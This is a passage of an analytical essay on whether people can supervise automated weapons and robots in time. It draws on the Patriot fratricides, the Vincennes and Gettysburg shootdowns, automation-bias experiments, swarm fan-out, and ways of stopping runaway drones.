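On this account, identification friend or foe (IFF) could hardly have corrected the mistake at the command post, because the track on the screen did not belong to an aircraft with a transponder. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had fired at a jet.

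The standby procedure was meant to put a human in the loop. The tactical director thought of "ready" as a stage before the decision to fire, but in automatic mode it removed the last obstacle to a launch, so he effectively approved an attack without realising it.

An Army board recommended a reprimand because it thought the tactical director had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch but had not done so. Hawley calls that hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Judging between them is hard without knowing what the tactical director could see in those seconds. The military took more than 20 months to release its report on White's death, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

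Outside experts had suspected radar interference years before Hawley's account. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist and longstanding critic of the Patriot, suggested that batteries close together had picked up each other's radar signals, and that their computers had then linked the resulting false targets to real aircraft. He also thought the missiles' homing was faulty, because two of them had changed course considerably to reach jets that were far from the expected flight paths.

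Hawley's account supports much of this for the F/A-18. It fits the Tornado less well, because the British board could explain that misidentification by the jet's real flight path, without any false target.

### What the Defense Science Board concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory board, judged the Patriot a substantial success in missile defence. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none caused damage or deaths. The board also counted 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Hawley counted 11 engagements in all, so two of the 11 hit friendly aircraft.

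The board pointed out that even very rare errors could be expected to kill somebody in such a crowded sky. There were about 60 Patriot batteries, and if each had tracked all 41,000 coalition flights once, there would have been

41,000 × 60 = 2,460,000

chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile. Two shootdowns would then be an error rate of less than one in a million. The real rate must have been higher, because no battery could see every flight. Even so, a test with a few thousand friendly flights could easily have produced no shootdowns at all.

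The board identified three main shortcomings. Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot batteries, radar planes and warships also shared far less information than people tended to assume, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Finally, operators had learned to trust the Patriot's software, and its largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but the war involved very few missiles. The board wanted operators to have more control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training.

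Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, told MIT Technology Review that two of the main shortcomings went beyond the Patriot itself. The company quoted the board accurately but left out the third shortcoming, which concerned the Patriot's own software and displays.

Giving people more control also weakened the defence against missiles. After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved the shot. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for approval, so the decision in effect took the Patriots out of the war. By luck, no more Iraqi ballistic missiles came.

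### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Iran later took the United States to court over the attack.

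Some American officers already had misgivings about how the Vincennes operated. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* quotes Captain Hattan of the frigate USS Sides on an earlier encounter, in which the Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers, wanted him to follow an Iranian warship at about 1,500 yards. Hattan protested over the radio because he thought this would inflame the situation. American forces had sunk much of Iran's navy less than two months earlier.

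Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American military's investigation of the shootdown. His team could compare the crew's recollections with recordings from Aegis, the ship's air-defence system of radars, computers and missiles. The recordings showed an aircraft that climbed after take-off and replied to IFF signals with a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and later that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up.

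The report that the airliner was an F-14 came from an operator who had seen a military IFF code. He had apparently left his equipment pointed at the area around the airport after the airliner moved away, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. A mix-up of track numbers may explain the reported descent. The ships' data network gave the airliner a new track number, and its old one went to another aircraft, so anyone who entered the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's altitude.

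Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and an unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. He described the crew's behaviour as "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once they expected an attack by an F-14, they made later information fit that expectation. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft might be a threat. The crew sent repeated radio warnings, but most went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, tracked the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat.

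Both the crew and the design of the system were partly at fault. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display during a gun battle.

*Machine Failing* traces the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, like the Dhahran failure, to weak links between users and software developers. Hawley remembered an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army issued the interface to soldiers anyway because it had already spent so much money on it.

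A fully automatic Aegis might still have shot down the airliner. The computers had recorded its altitude and speed correctly, but someone still had to infer from those figures that it was an airliner. An automatic mode with criteria as broad as the Patriot's could have made the same mistake faster.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded more than ten others during an exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. A computer can aim the gun's two 35-millimetre barrels by motor. Early press reports suggested that a software fault had made the gun swing round and fire. Others suspected a mechanical fault or poor maintenance. People still cite the accident as a case of a robot killing its own side.

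The South African defence ministry announced in early 2008 that its inquiry had found a mechanical failure. If that is right, we can learn little from Lohatla about software that selects targets. The case still shows that a supervisor can do little once a powered gun fires in the wrong direction. The two barrels of the gun at Lohatla together fire about 18 rounds a second, so a burst can kill many people before anybody reaches a switch.

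### The cruiser Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, fired two missiles at American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew ejected just before the missile hit, and rescuers pulled them from the water. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Nobody died, but the inquiry describes in unusual detail how a modern crew can misidentify a friendly aircraft.

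The strike group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen a few hours earlier, and the Houthis had answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. On the Gettysburg, the crew took the first jet for another of these missiles. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes at length from the Navy's investigation, which found faults in nearly every source of information that could have corrected them:

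- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar.
- Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had repeatedly failed in the preceding days and hours.
- The IFF system sometimes showed old information or failed to match its replies with other tracking data.

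The people on watch did not know that the IFF was faulty. The Washington Times (2025) reports that they had taken over during a shift change while the jets were returning, and saw the jets as unknown contacts. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

One operator apparently did identify the jet from its radar emissions. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO blog post, suggests that he reported this by pressing a button instead of saying it aloud, and that the report got stuck in the computer system. The Navy had reportedly known about that kind of fault since 2021. A blog post is weaker evidence than the investigation, but its account is consistent with the investigators' complaint that the captain's subordinates did not challenge him forcefully enough.

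Soon after the first launch, a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain could have ordered a halt but did not do so for almost five minutes. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire were unheard or ignored. The two launches came within about a minute of each other, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second. The crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

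Automation therefore contributed to the misidentification, though the captain made the decision to fire. Investigators judged that decision wrong given all the information available to him, and concluded that people at several levels could have prevented it. But a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and required a software fix. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

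U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions none of this. Its short summary attributes the accident to a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion. The training was poor, as the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. But on its own, the press release gives the impression that the equipment worked.

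### Who could have stopped the shots

The time available ranged from seconds to several minutes. The Tornado's crew had even longer, since their IFF may have been silent for the whole mission, but they had no way of knowing that.

| Accident | Who could have stopped it | Time available | Why they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The Patriot crew | About 60 seconds | The screen showed a missile coming at them, IFF brought no answer, and they had learned to fire early and trust the system |
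| Tornado, 2003 | The jet's own crew, by following the procedure for a failed IFF | Possibly the whole mission | The cockpit gave no warning of the fault |
| F/A-18, 2003 | The Patriot battalion's tactical director | Unclear before his order; afterwards, only the missiles' flight time | He did not realise that a ready launcher would fire automatically |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The captain of the Vincennes | About 220 seconds | His crew told him that a climbing airliner was a descending fighter |
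| Lohatla, 2007 | The gun's crew | Probably a second or two | The gun fired faster than anybody could react |
| Gettysburg, first jet, 2024 | The cruiser's captain | Unclear | The jet looked like a missile, IFF was faulty, and nobody corrected him forcefully |
| Gettysburg, second jet, 2024 | The captain, or the strike group's battle watch captain | About 60 seconds after the first launch | The cruiser's crew were confused about what they were shooting at, and no order to cease fire came for almost five minutes |

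## Can a person watching a robot notice in time that it is going wrong?

A person can notice some failures, but this is harder for someone supervising a robot than for someone operating it. A pilot who steers left and sees the drone turn right knows at once that something is wrong. A supervisor has not ordered each movement and so has to work out what the robot should be doing, often from the same screen that displays the robot's own conclusions.

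### Why watching is harder than operating

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Major General Michael Vane, then chief of the US Army's air defence branch, asked in an email how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley received the email and later wrote a paper explaining why crews perform badly in that minute.

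Attention suffers first, because staying alert while nothing happens is tiring and stressful, and people cannot keep it up for long. Automation gives the crew less to do but can give them more to monitor, because a complex system has more parts. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect constant vigilance from people in this position.

Crews check a system less as they come to trust it. After months of seeing it get everything right, they have little reason to question the next result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied.

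Suppose two systems each classify 20 objects a day. The first is wrong once in 10 times, so its supervisor sees two mistakes a day and learns what they look like. The second is wrong once in 1,000 times, so its supervisor sees a mistake about every 50 days and may not recognise it. The second system is still safer, even if its supervisor catches no mistakes and so adds nothing to its safety. Over 1,000 objects, a supervisor who catches 90 of the first system's 100 mistakes leaves 10 uncorrected, while the second system makes only one.

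Skills also fade when a machine does the work. Hawley points to airline pilots who rely heavily on automatic flight controls and become worse at flying by hand. Simulator sessions help, but the extreme situations where a person most needs to step in are the hardest to simulate.

Finally, a supervisor who has not been making the decisions must quickly work out what is going on, which psychologists call regaining "situation awareness". The crew need to know what the object is, what the system has already done and what it will do next. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown had lost track of what the system would do next. Hawley expects people in self-driving cars to have the same difficulty when they suddenly have to take the wheel. He borrows the phrase "dangerous middle ground" for machines that are too automated for people to follow closely and too unreliable to leave alone.

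### What Hawley's team found in the Patriot units

Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate in early 2004. He worried about a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot crews, a "lack of cognizance" of what their screens showed, and "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train and work. Hawley describes the results in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

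The team reported two main problems. Designers had automated every function they could and left the operators with whatever remained, mostly watching the machine and overriding its mistakes. The crews also relied on the machine far more than its performance justified. The team put little of the blame on the crews and traced their behaviour to decisions that engineers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

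Its first recommendation was to redesign the system so that operators really made the decision to fire. In response, the Army added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. Weapon Safe replaced the improvised practice of keeping launchers on standby.

The team's second recommendation was to develop expertise, meaning the ability to think through an unfamiliar situation instead of repeating a drill. According to Hawley, this takes several years of full-time work, but the Army regularly moved people to other jobs before then. Staff at an advanced training facility often had to teach visiting crews the basics first.

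The team and the Army's air defence school tested a different kind of training on members of a working Patriot unit. Expert soldiers taught them through "deliberate practice", which means working repeatedly on difficult tasks to correct particular weaknesses. Hawley says the trial succeeded on every criterion but gives no figures. Afterwards, the Army let units obtain the extra training equipment but did little to change how instructors taught, which the team had considered most important.

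By 2017, Hawley saw some improvement. The Army had accepted that the Patriot could be wrong and had increased oversight of decisions to fire. Trainees practised on incidents like those of 2003 and learned to query the system about its classifications. But training was not much longer, and crews still changed jobs too soon to become fully proficient. Similar mistakes still happened in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

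Hawley was judging how well the Army had followed his advice, but others reached similar conclusions. The Army's board of inquiry thought the Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, Michael Gilmore, said the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley's assessment is nearly ten years old, so it is weak evidence about today's crews.

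### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

Excessive reliance on a machine, which researchers call "automation bias", can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Most of the experimental evidence on the use of force concerns errors of commission.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people controlled a simulated armed drone. The researchers reminded participants beforehand that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, participants could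 change their answer, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot had said that it could be wrong, and its advice was random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment, which had 135 people from a university sample, and in 67.3% of cases in the second, which had 423 people online. Accuracy in the second experiment fell from 65.0% before the robot's advice to 41.3% when it disagreed, which is worse than guessing. This happened because participants' initial identifications were right about two-thirds of the time, so a robot that disagreed at random was usually wrong.

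The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, participants reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed with them and 65.1% when a plain machine with a text box did. The plain machine is closer to what a soldier would see.

The task tested memory under conditions designed to make people unsure, and participants never learned whether their answers were right. They also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so it was reasonable to change an uncertain answer when the robot disagreed. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had started out more confident (about 66 on a 100-point scale) than those who changed it (about 49). The results therefore show how strongly people can defer when they are unsure, but not how often trained crews would do so.

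In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received right or wrong advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with some background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI. But these figures include people who switched to a correct answer, so they measure reliance rather than error. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than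 chance, so many had good reason to want advice.

Soldiers may be less likely than civilians to follow wrong advice from an AI. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%, including trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of civilians' followed it, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

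The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when its description mentioned extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The civilians switched at almost the same rate in both situations, 11.7% and 11.4%.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets started out much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, and knew more about AI. The civilians had taken the test in 2022, before AI tools were so widespread. The cadets were also answering a survey for a small course bonus, so their results may not apply to a tired crew under attack.

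People may be more sceptical when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military dilemmas, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. These are their own accounts, though, and people may rely on a machine more than they admit. A Patriot crew also mostly has to identify objects, which is closer to the tasks in which people deferred.

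None of these experiments involved a long, quiet watch. Participants knew each round required a decision, so the researchers could not count errors of omission, which are probably the main danger for a human on the loop. The aircraft and drone tests also asked people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. A Patriot operator sees the computer's classification from the start and may never form an independent opinion.

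### How many robots can one person supervise?

The number of robots that one person can handle is called the "fan-out". Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot works after each instruction and how much of the operator's time it takes up. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term "neglect time" for how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. "Interaction time" is how long the person needs to put it right. The usual formula is

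fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1.

Suppose a patrol drone can safely fly alone for five minutes, or 300 seconds, and each intervention takes 30 seconds. While it flies alone, the operator has time to attend to 300 ÷ 30 = 10 other drones. Adding the first drone gives a fan-out of 11.

The answer depends heavily on both times. The table shows what happens if the operator needs another 15 seconds to remember what each drone was doing, or if the drones start to go wrong after two minutes instead of five.

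| Neglect time (seconds) | Interaction time (seconds) | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 11 |
| 300 | 45 | 7.7 |
| 120 | 30 | 5 |
| 120 | 45 | 3.7 |

Even these numbers are optimistic. The operator with 11 drones is busy every second, and the formula assumes the drones need help one after another. If all 11 need it at once, the last will wait five minutes. That may be acceptable for a drone that is circling, but not for one about to attack the wrong vehicle.

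The operator also has to guess how long each drone can be left alone. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separate the time a robot can manage alone from the time a person thinks it can. An operator who underestimates this time will check too often and handle fewer robots, while one who overestimates it may return after something has gone wrong. They found that the two most common earlier models overestimated how many robots people could handle.

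In a US military programme called OFFSET, one person directed a swarm of about 100 ground robots and drones. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!" The researchers measured the workload of two swarm commanders during exercises in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Of the 12,181 usable workload estimates, based on body-sensor readings and other measurements, 3.2% (about 390) indicated overload.

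The commanders did not supervise the robots one by one. If they had, the formula shows that a fan-out of 100 with 30-second interventions would have required each robot to work alone for 99 × 30 = 2,970 seconds, or almost 50 minutes. Instead, they wore virtual-reality headsets and chose tactics such as surveying a building, and software could pick suitable vehicles and replace those with low batteries. Julie Adams, in an account from Oregon State University, compares the commander to an American football quarterback choosing a play, and says that one person could not drive so many vehicles individually. If 100 robots work in 10 groups, the operator in the first example could handle them, provided that a whole group needs no more attention than a single drone did.

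The trial had only two commanders, but it is good evidence that one trained person can direct a large swarm and much weaker evidence that this person would notice one robot going wrong. A low workload may even mean that the commander is not looking at individual robots. The robots also did not have to recognise real people or weapons, because the organisers had marked enemies and civilians with printed tags designed for cameras to read easily.

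Not every OFFSET team relied on one person. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team with five roles, including a commander who planned the mission, an operator who instructed the swarm and an engineer who looked after its health. A claim that one person can control 100 robots may therefore leave out much of the staff.

Swarms also change size during a mission as robots crash or new ones arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated swarms of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to say what colour it was. Changes of two or four drones from one clip to the next had no clear effect on accuracy. Compared with their results for unchanged swarms of the same size, people did worse when the swarm had grown by eight or more drones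 and slightly better when it had shrunk by that many.

The participants were members of the public, and software could often report a missing drone automatically. But a sudden batch of reinforcements is quite likely in battle, and it could make the supervisor less reliable just when there is more to watch.

### When approval becomes a formality

A system with a human in the loop needs that person's approval to act, whereas a system with a human on the loop can act unless the person intervenes. But approval is little safeguard if the person always gives it. American air and missile defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, officials would claim to meet the requirement even when it meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice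 fully automated.

In the best-known allegation of this kind, journalists reported in 2024 that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds checking each target in Gaza proposed by Lavender, a program that searches databases for suspected fighters. Lavender is not a robot. It produces lists of people, and other people and weapons carried out the strikes. But a person who approves a robot's targets could face the same pressure to decide quickly.

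An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target could approve 180 an hour. Whether that is too fast depends on what the officer can see. Twenty seconds of live video may be enough to confirm that a vehicle is launching rockets. But an officer probably could not establish in 20 seconds, from a name and a computer's assessment, that a man belongs to an armed group. The officer could check for obvious mistakes but would have to trust the computer's assessment that he is a member.

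Kahn and colleagues think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they say Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. They make this point only in a footnote and say the controversy is outside their paper's scope, so the footnote does not settle the matter. If they are right, the most important human decision came earlier, when commanders chose what level of confidence to require from the program. An officer who then approved a doubtful name might have been following the rules rather than showing automation bias.

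The pressure to approve quickly also exists outside Israel. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System to help find and identify targets, performed comparably to a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If they handle as many targets as that cell did, each person is responsible for about 100 times as many. Software can do much of the searching and sorting, but if people still have to check the results, they have far less time for each one.

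Approval rates alone cannot show whether reviewers are really checking the proposed targets, because a careful reviewer could also approve 99% of them if 99% were correct. A better test would be to include some targets known to be wrong in an exercise and count how many the reviewers reject.

### Do better displays, training and smaller swarms help?

Some researchers think that because machines are hard to watch, the whole system should be designed differently, without giving up human control. Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that military targeting can involve hundreds of people working for months, and that people also set the limits within which an automated weapon operates. The person at the screen is therefore only one of several safeguards. This is a fair point about planned strikes, but people who worked on a target weeks earlier cannot notice a fault that appears during the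 attack.

Better displays can help if they encourage people to check a machine's output for themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found such designs the most effective. Simplistic or confusing explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A screen that displays "missile, 95% certain" may therefore be worse than one that shows the object's speed, height and course so the crew can compare them with those of a real missile.

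Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced excessive trust, but the task was planning healthy meals. In their own experiment, participants had to answer before getting the robot's advice, and they still reversed most of the answers that the advice contradicted. Asking people for a first opinion is apparently not enough if they have no further evidence to check.

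The evidence for training is more encouraging, though incomplete. The West Point results fit the idea that military education helps, and the Patriot training trial reportedly went well, but neither measured how crews perform after hours on watch. Hawley would give trainees difficult cases in which the machine is sometimes wrong, so that they learn when to trust it. This would also help crews of very reliable systems, because an instructor can show them more mistakes in a week than they would otherwise see in years.

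Giving each person fewer robots should leave more time to notice and understand a problem. In the first fan-out example, an operator with five drones instead of 11 would be busy for 150 seconds in every 330 and could use the rest to check for problems. Hunt and colleagues also recommend adding robots a few at a time where possible. But an operator with one robot can still become bored, and smaller swarms require more trained people, while armed forces often hope that using robots will let them need fewer.

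Closer supervision can be dangerous when an attack is fast. If an operator needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, a battery facing 20 missiles in one minute can fire at only six of them. Hawley criticises the Patriot but thinks a highly automated mode is clearly necessary against such an attack. He wants crews to use it only when the situation requires it, so somebody has to recognise in time that a mass attack is real.

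## Can a person stop a failing robot, and what does it do when the radio link is lost?

A person who notices that a robot is failing can stop it only if there is enough time, the order reaches the robot, and the robot still responds. If the radio link is lost, the robot has to rely on preprogrammed instructions. Those instructions may not suit the situation, and sometimes the robot does not carry them out.

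### How much time is left

An operator can stop an attack if

time to notice + time to decide + signal delay < time left.

Suppose an attack drone is 500 metres from a vehicle and flying at 25 metres per second when its software switches to the wrong vehicle. It will hit in 20 seconds. If the operator needs eight seconds to notice and five to decide, and an order to abort takes one second to arrive, the order reaches the drone after 14 seconds, when it is still 150 metres away. If the operator takes 15 seconds to notice, the order arrives after 21 seconds, one second after the drone hits.

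The drone also needs time to turn away, so the real margin is smaller. If turning takes two seconds, the operator has to notice the mistake within 20 − 5 − 1 − 2 = 12 seconds. People who supervise machines that usually work are often slower than that. In the earlier fan-out example, each intervention took 30 seconds, so an operator could miss the whole attack while helping another drone.

An incoming missile usually leaves less time. Suppose a ship's radar detects an object 10 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second, and the ship's gun will fire automatically when the object is 1.5 kilometres away. If the object is a friendly aircraft, the operator has 8,500 ÷ 300 ≈ 28 seconds to stop the gun. An operator who again needs 13 seconds to notice and decide would be in time. At 900 metres per second, the same operator would have only about nine seconds and would be too late. If the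 gun needs approval to fire, the deadline is the same, but if the operator misses it, the gun does not fire at a real missile.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) compares such cases to a self-driving car at motorway speed in dense traffic, where giving an inattentive passenger a steering wheel creates only "the illusion of control". He adds that operators may not realise anything is wrong until after the first wrong attack. Stopping the weapon then can still prevent further harm. On the Gettysburg, a quick order might have kept the cruiser from firing at the second jet after the first was lost.

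### Ways of stopping a robot

Operators usually try to stop a failing robot by sending an abort command over the ordinary control link. This needs no extra equipment, but the link may be down, or the fault may be in the software that has to obey the command. Scharre warned in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* that software "kill switches" help only while the link works and the system still responds to commands.

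A separate termination channel avoids some of these problems. It has its own receiver, which can cut the engine or set off a charge without going through the main computer. But a jammer may block both channels, and the robot may be out of the transmitter's range. Any destruct mechanism also gives people a way to destroy a healthy machine by mistake. A wire from an operator's headset once pressed the space bar and started the self-destruct mechanism of a Fire Scout, a US Navy robot helicopter, according to a Pentagon test report cited by the blog Christian Fighter Pilot. (The blog considers the headlines about this sensational and suggests that one keystroke could not have destroyed the helicopter.)

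A person can physically disconnect a machine, such as by pulling a plug, even if its radio and software have failed. The Patriot crews of 2003 could reach their equipment and could have disabled it to prevent further shootdowns. Nobody can unplug a drone in flight, and approaching a runaway vehicle on land or water is dangerous.

During a test at a California harbour on 23 June 2025 for Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of drones quickly, support vessels were towing drone boats out to sea with their engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off. One boat's autonomy mode then came on, according to journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). Its software required it to stay 80 metres from all other objects, which was impossible on a tow rope. The boat sped up and slowed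 down, swung back and forth in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The drone boat then turned and came towards him at speed.

The captain had no way to take control of the drone boat during the three-minute incident. Another captain steered his own vessel between them, and a third towboat rescued the man, who was not seriously injured.

Investigators found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled a safety lock. The Navy's less specific account, in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, is that an "inadvertent command" turned on the engine. An anonymous source told Reuters that software failures also contributed, including poor communication between the boat's systems and another company's autonomy software. The accounts agree that a command was sent by mistake, but it is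 unclear how much the software made things worse. Engineers later added a physical button to block such accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

Stopping one robot may not be enough if others are still moving. In another Navy test in July 2025, a drone boat made by Saronic stalled unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a boat made by BlackSea hit the stalled boat's side and flew over its deck. The Maritime Executive, which described a video of the collision, thought the second boat then continued on its course.

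### Shooting down one's own drone

If nothing else works, armed forces may have to destroy their own robot. Early on 13 September 2009, US controllers lost contact with an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan, and it flew towards the border with Tajikistan. They tried repeatedly to regain control before commanders sent an F-15E fighter, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010). The pilot fired a Sidewinder missile at the drone. Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* describes this as the first time a human pilot had to shoot down an errant drone. The Reaper crashed into a remote mountainside, and the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* mentions no civilian casualties.

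On 5 October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down an S-70 Okhotnik, a large Russian stealth drone, over Ukrainian territory. The War Zone's *Why Did Russia Just Shoot Down Its Own Fighter-Sized S-70 Hunter Drone* calls this bizarre because the fighter had to fly over heavily defended territory. The British defence ministry thought Russia had probably lost control of the drone and wanted to keep it out of Ukrainian hands, according to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*. Ukrainian forces still recovered the wreckage, which Tirpak (2024), in *Why Russia Shot Down Its Own S-70 Drone Over Ukraine*, calls a potential intelligence windfall.

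A drone that lands intact can be even more valuable to an enemy who captures it. After a Reaper lost power over the Middle East, its crew glided it for nearly ten minutes and made a forced landing. White (2026) reports in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* that US forces then destroyed it on the ground. An air force worried about capture may have to destroy a drone even after a successful emergency landing.

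### How much harm a robot can do first

Scharre measures the danger of a runaway weapon by its "damage potential", the harm it could do before a person can correct it. This depends on how destructive the weapon is, what surrounds it, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long it takes to correct. If nobody regains control, only the weapon's ammunition, range and endurance limit the harm.

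Suppose a faulty drone carries four missiles and can attack every two minutes. If the operator regains control after five minutes, the drone could already have made three wrong attacks, at zero, two and four minutes. After half an hour, it could have used all four missiles. A one-way attack drone with the same fault can attack only once, however long it is out of control. But 50 such drones could make 50 wrong attacks, so Scharre also adds up the damage potential of all weapons of one type in use at the same time.

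Scharre compares two weapons that hunt enemy radars. The Harpy destroys itself when it attacks, so it can destroy at most one wrong target. A reusable drone that attacked radars without human approval, which Scharre treats as hypothetical, could repeat its mistake until it ran out of missiles. An operator who had to approve each attack could see that the first had hit the wrong target and stop the second. This is a good argument for a human in the loop even if the person recognises targets no better than the machine does.

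Damage potential does not include how often a weapon fails, which Scharre treats as the other half of the risk. A ship's gun with a full magazine may be safer than a drone with one grenade if the gun almost never picks a wrong target. The measure also leaves out the harm from having too little ammunition, such as when an air-defence battery runs out during a missile attack. It is practical because commanders know a weapon's ammunition, range and endurance before launch, while they usually have to guess its failure rate in battle.

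### Limits that need no operator

Some limits on a robot work even when nobody is watching it. Wood (2023) explains in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that the Pentagon's directive requires autonomous weapons to operate within limits of time and place and to have clear procedures for switching them on and off.

To stay within a limit in space, often called a geofence, the robot compares its position with a stored boundary and turns back or shuts down if it gets too close. This works only if the measured position is correct, so a drone that receives false satellite signals may cross the boundary while its computer still calculates that it is well inside.

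A time limit is harder for an enemy to defeat because the robot can carry its own clock. Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second and has enough battery for 30 minutes. Without a timer, it could end up as far as 45 kilometres away. A timer that ends the flight after two minutes reduces this distance to three kilometres and the area the drone could reach by a factor of 15², or 225. But a drone with only two minutes to search may find nothing.

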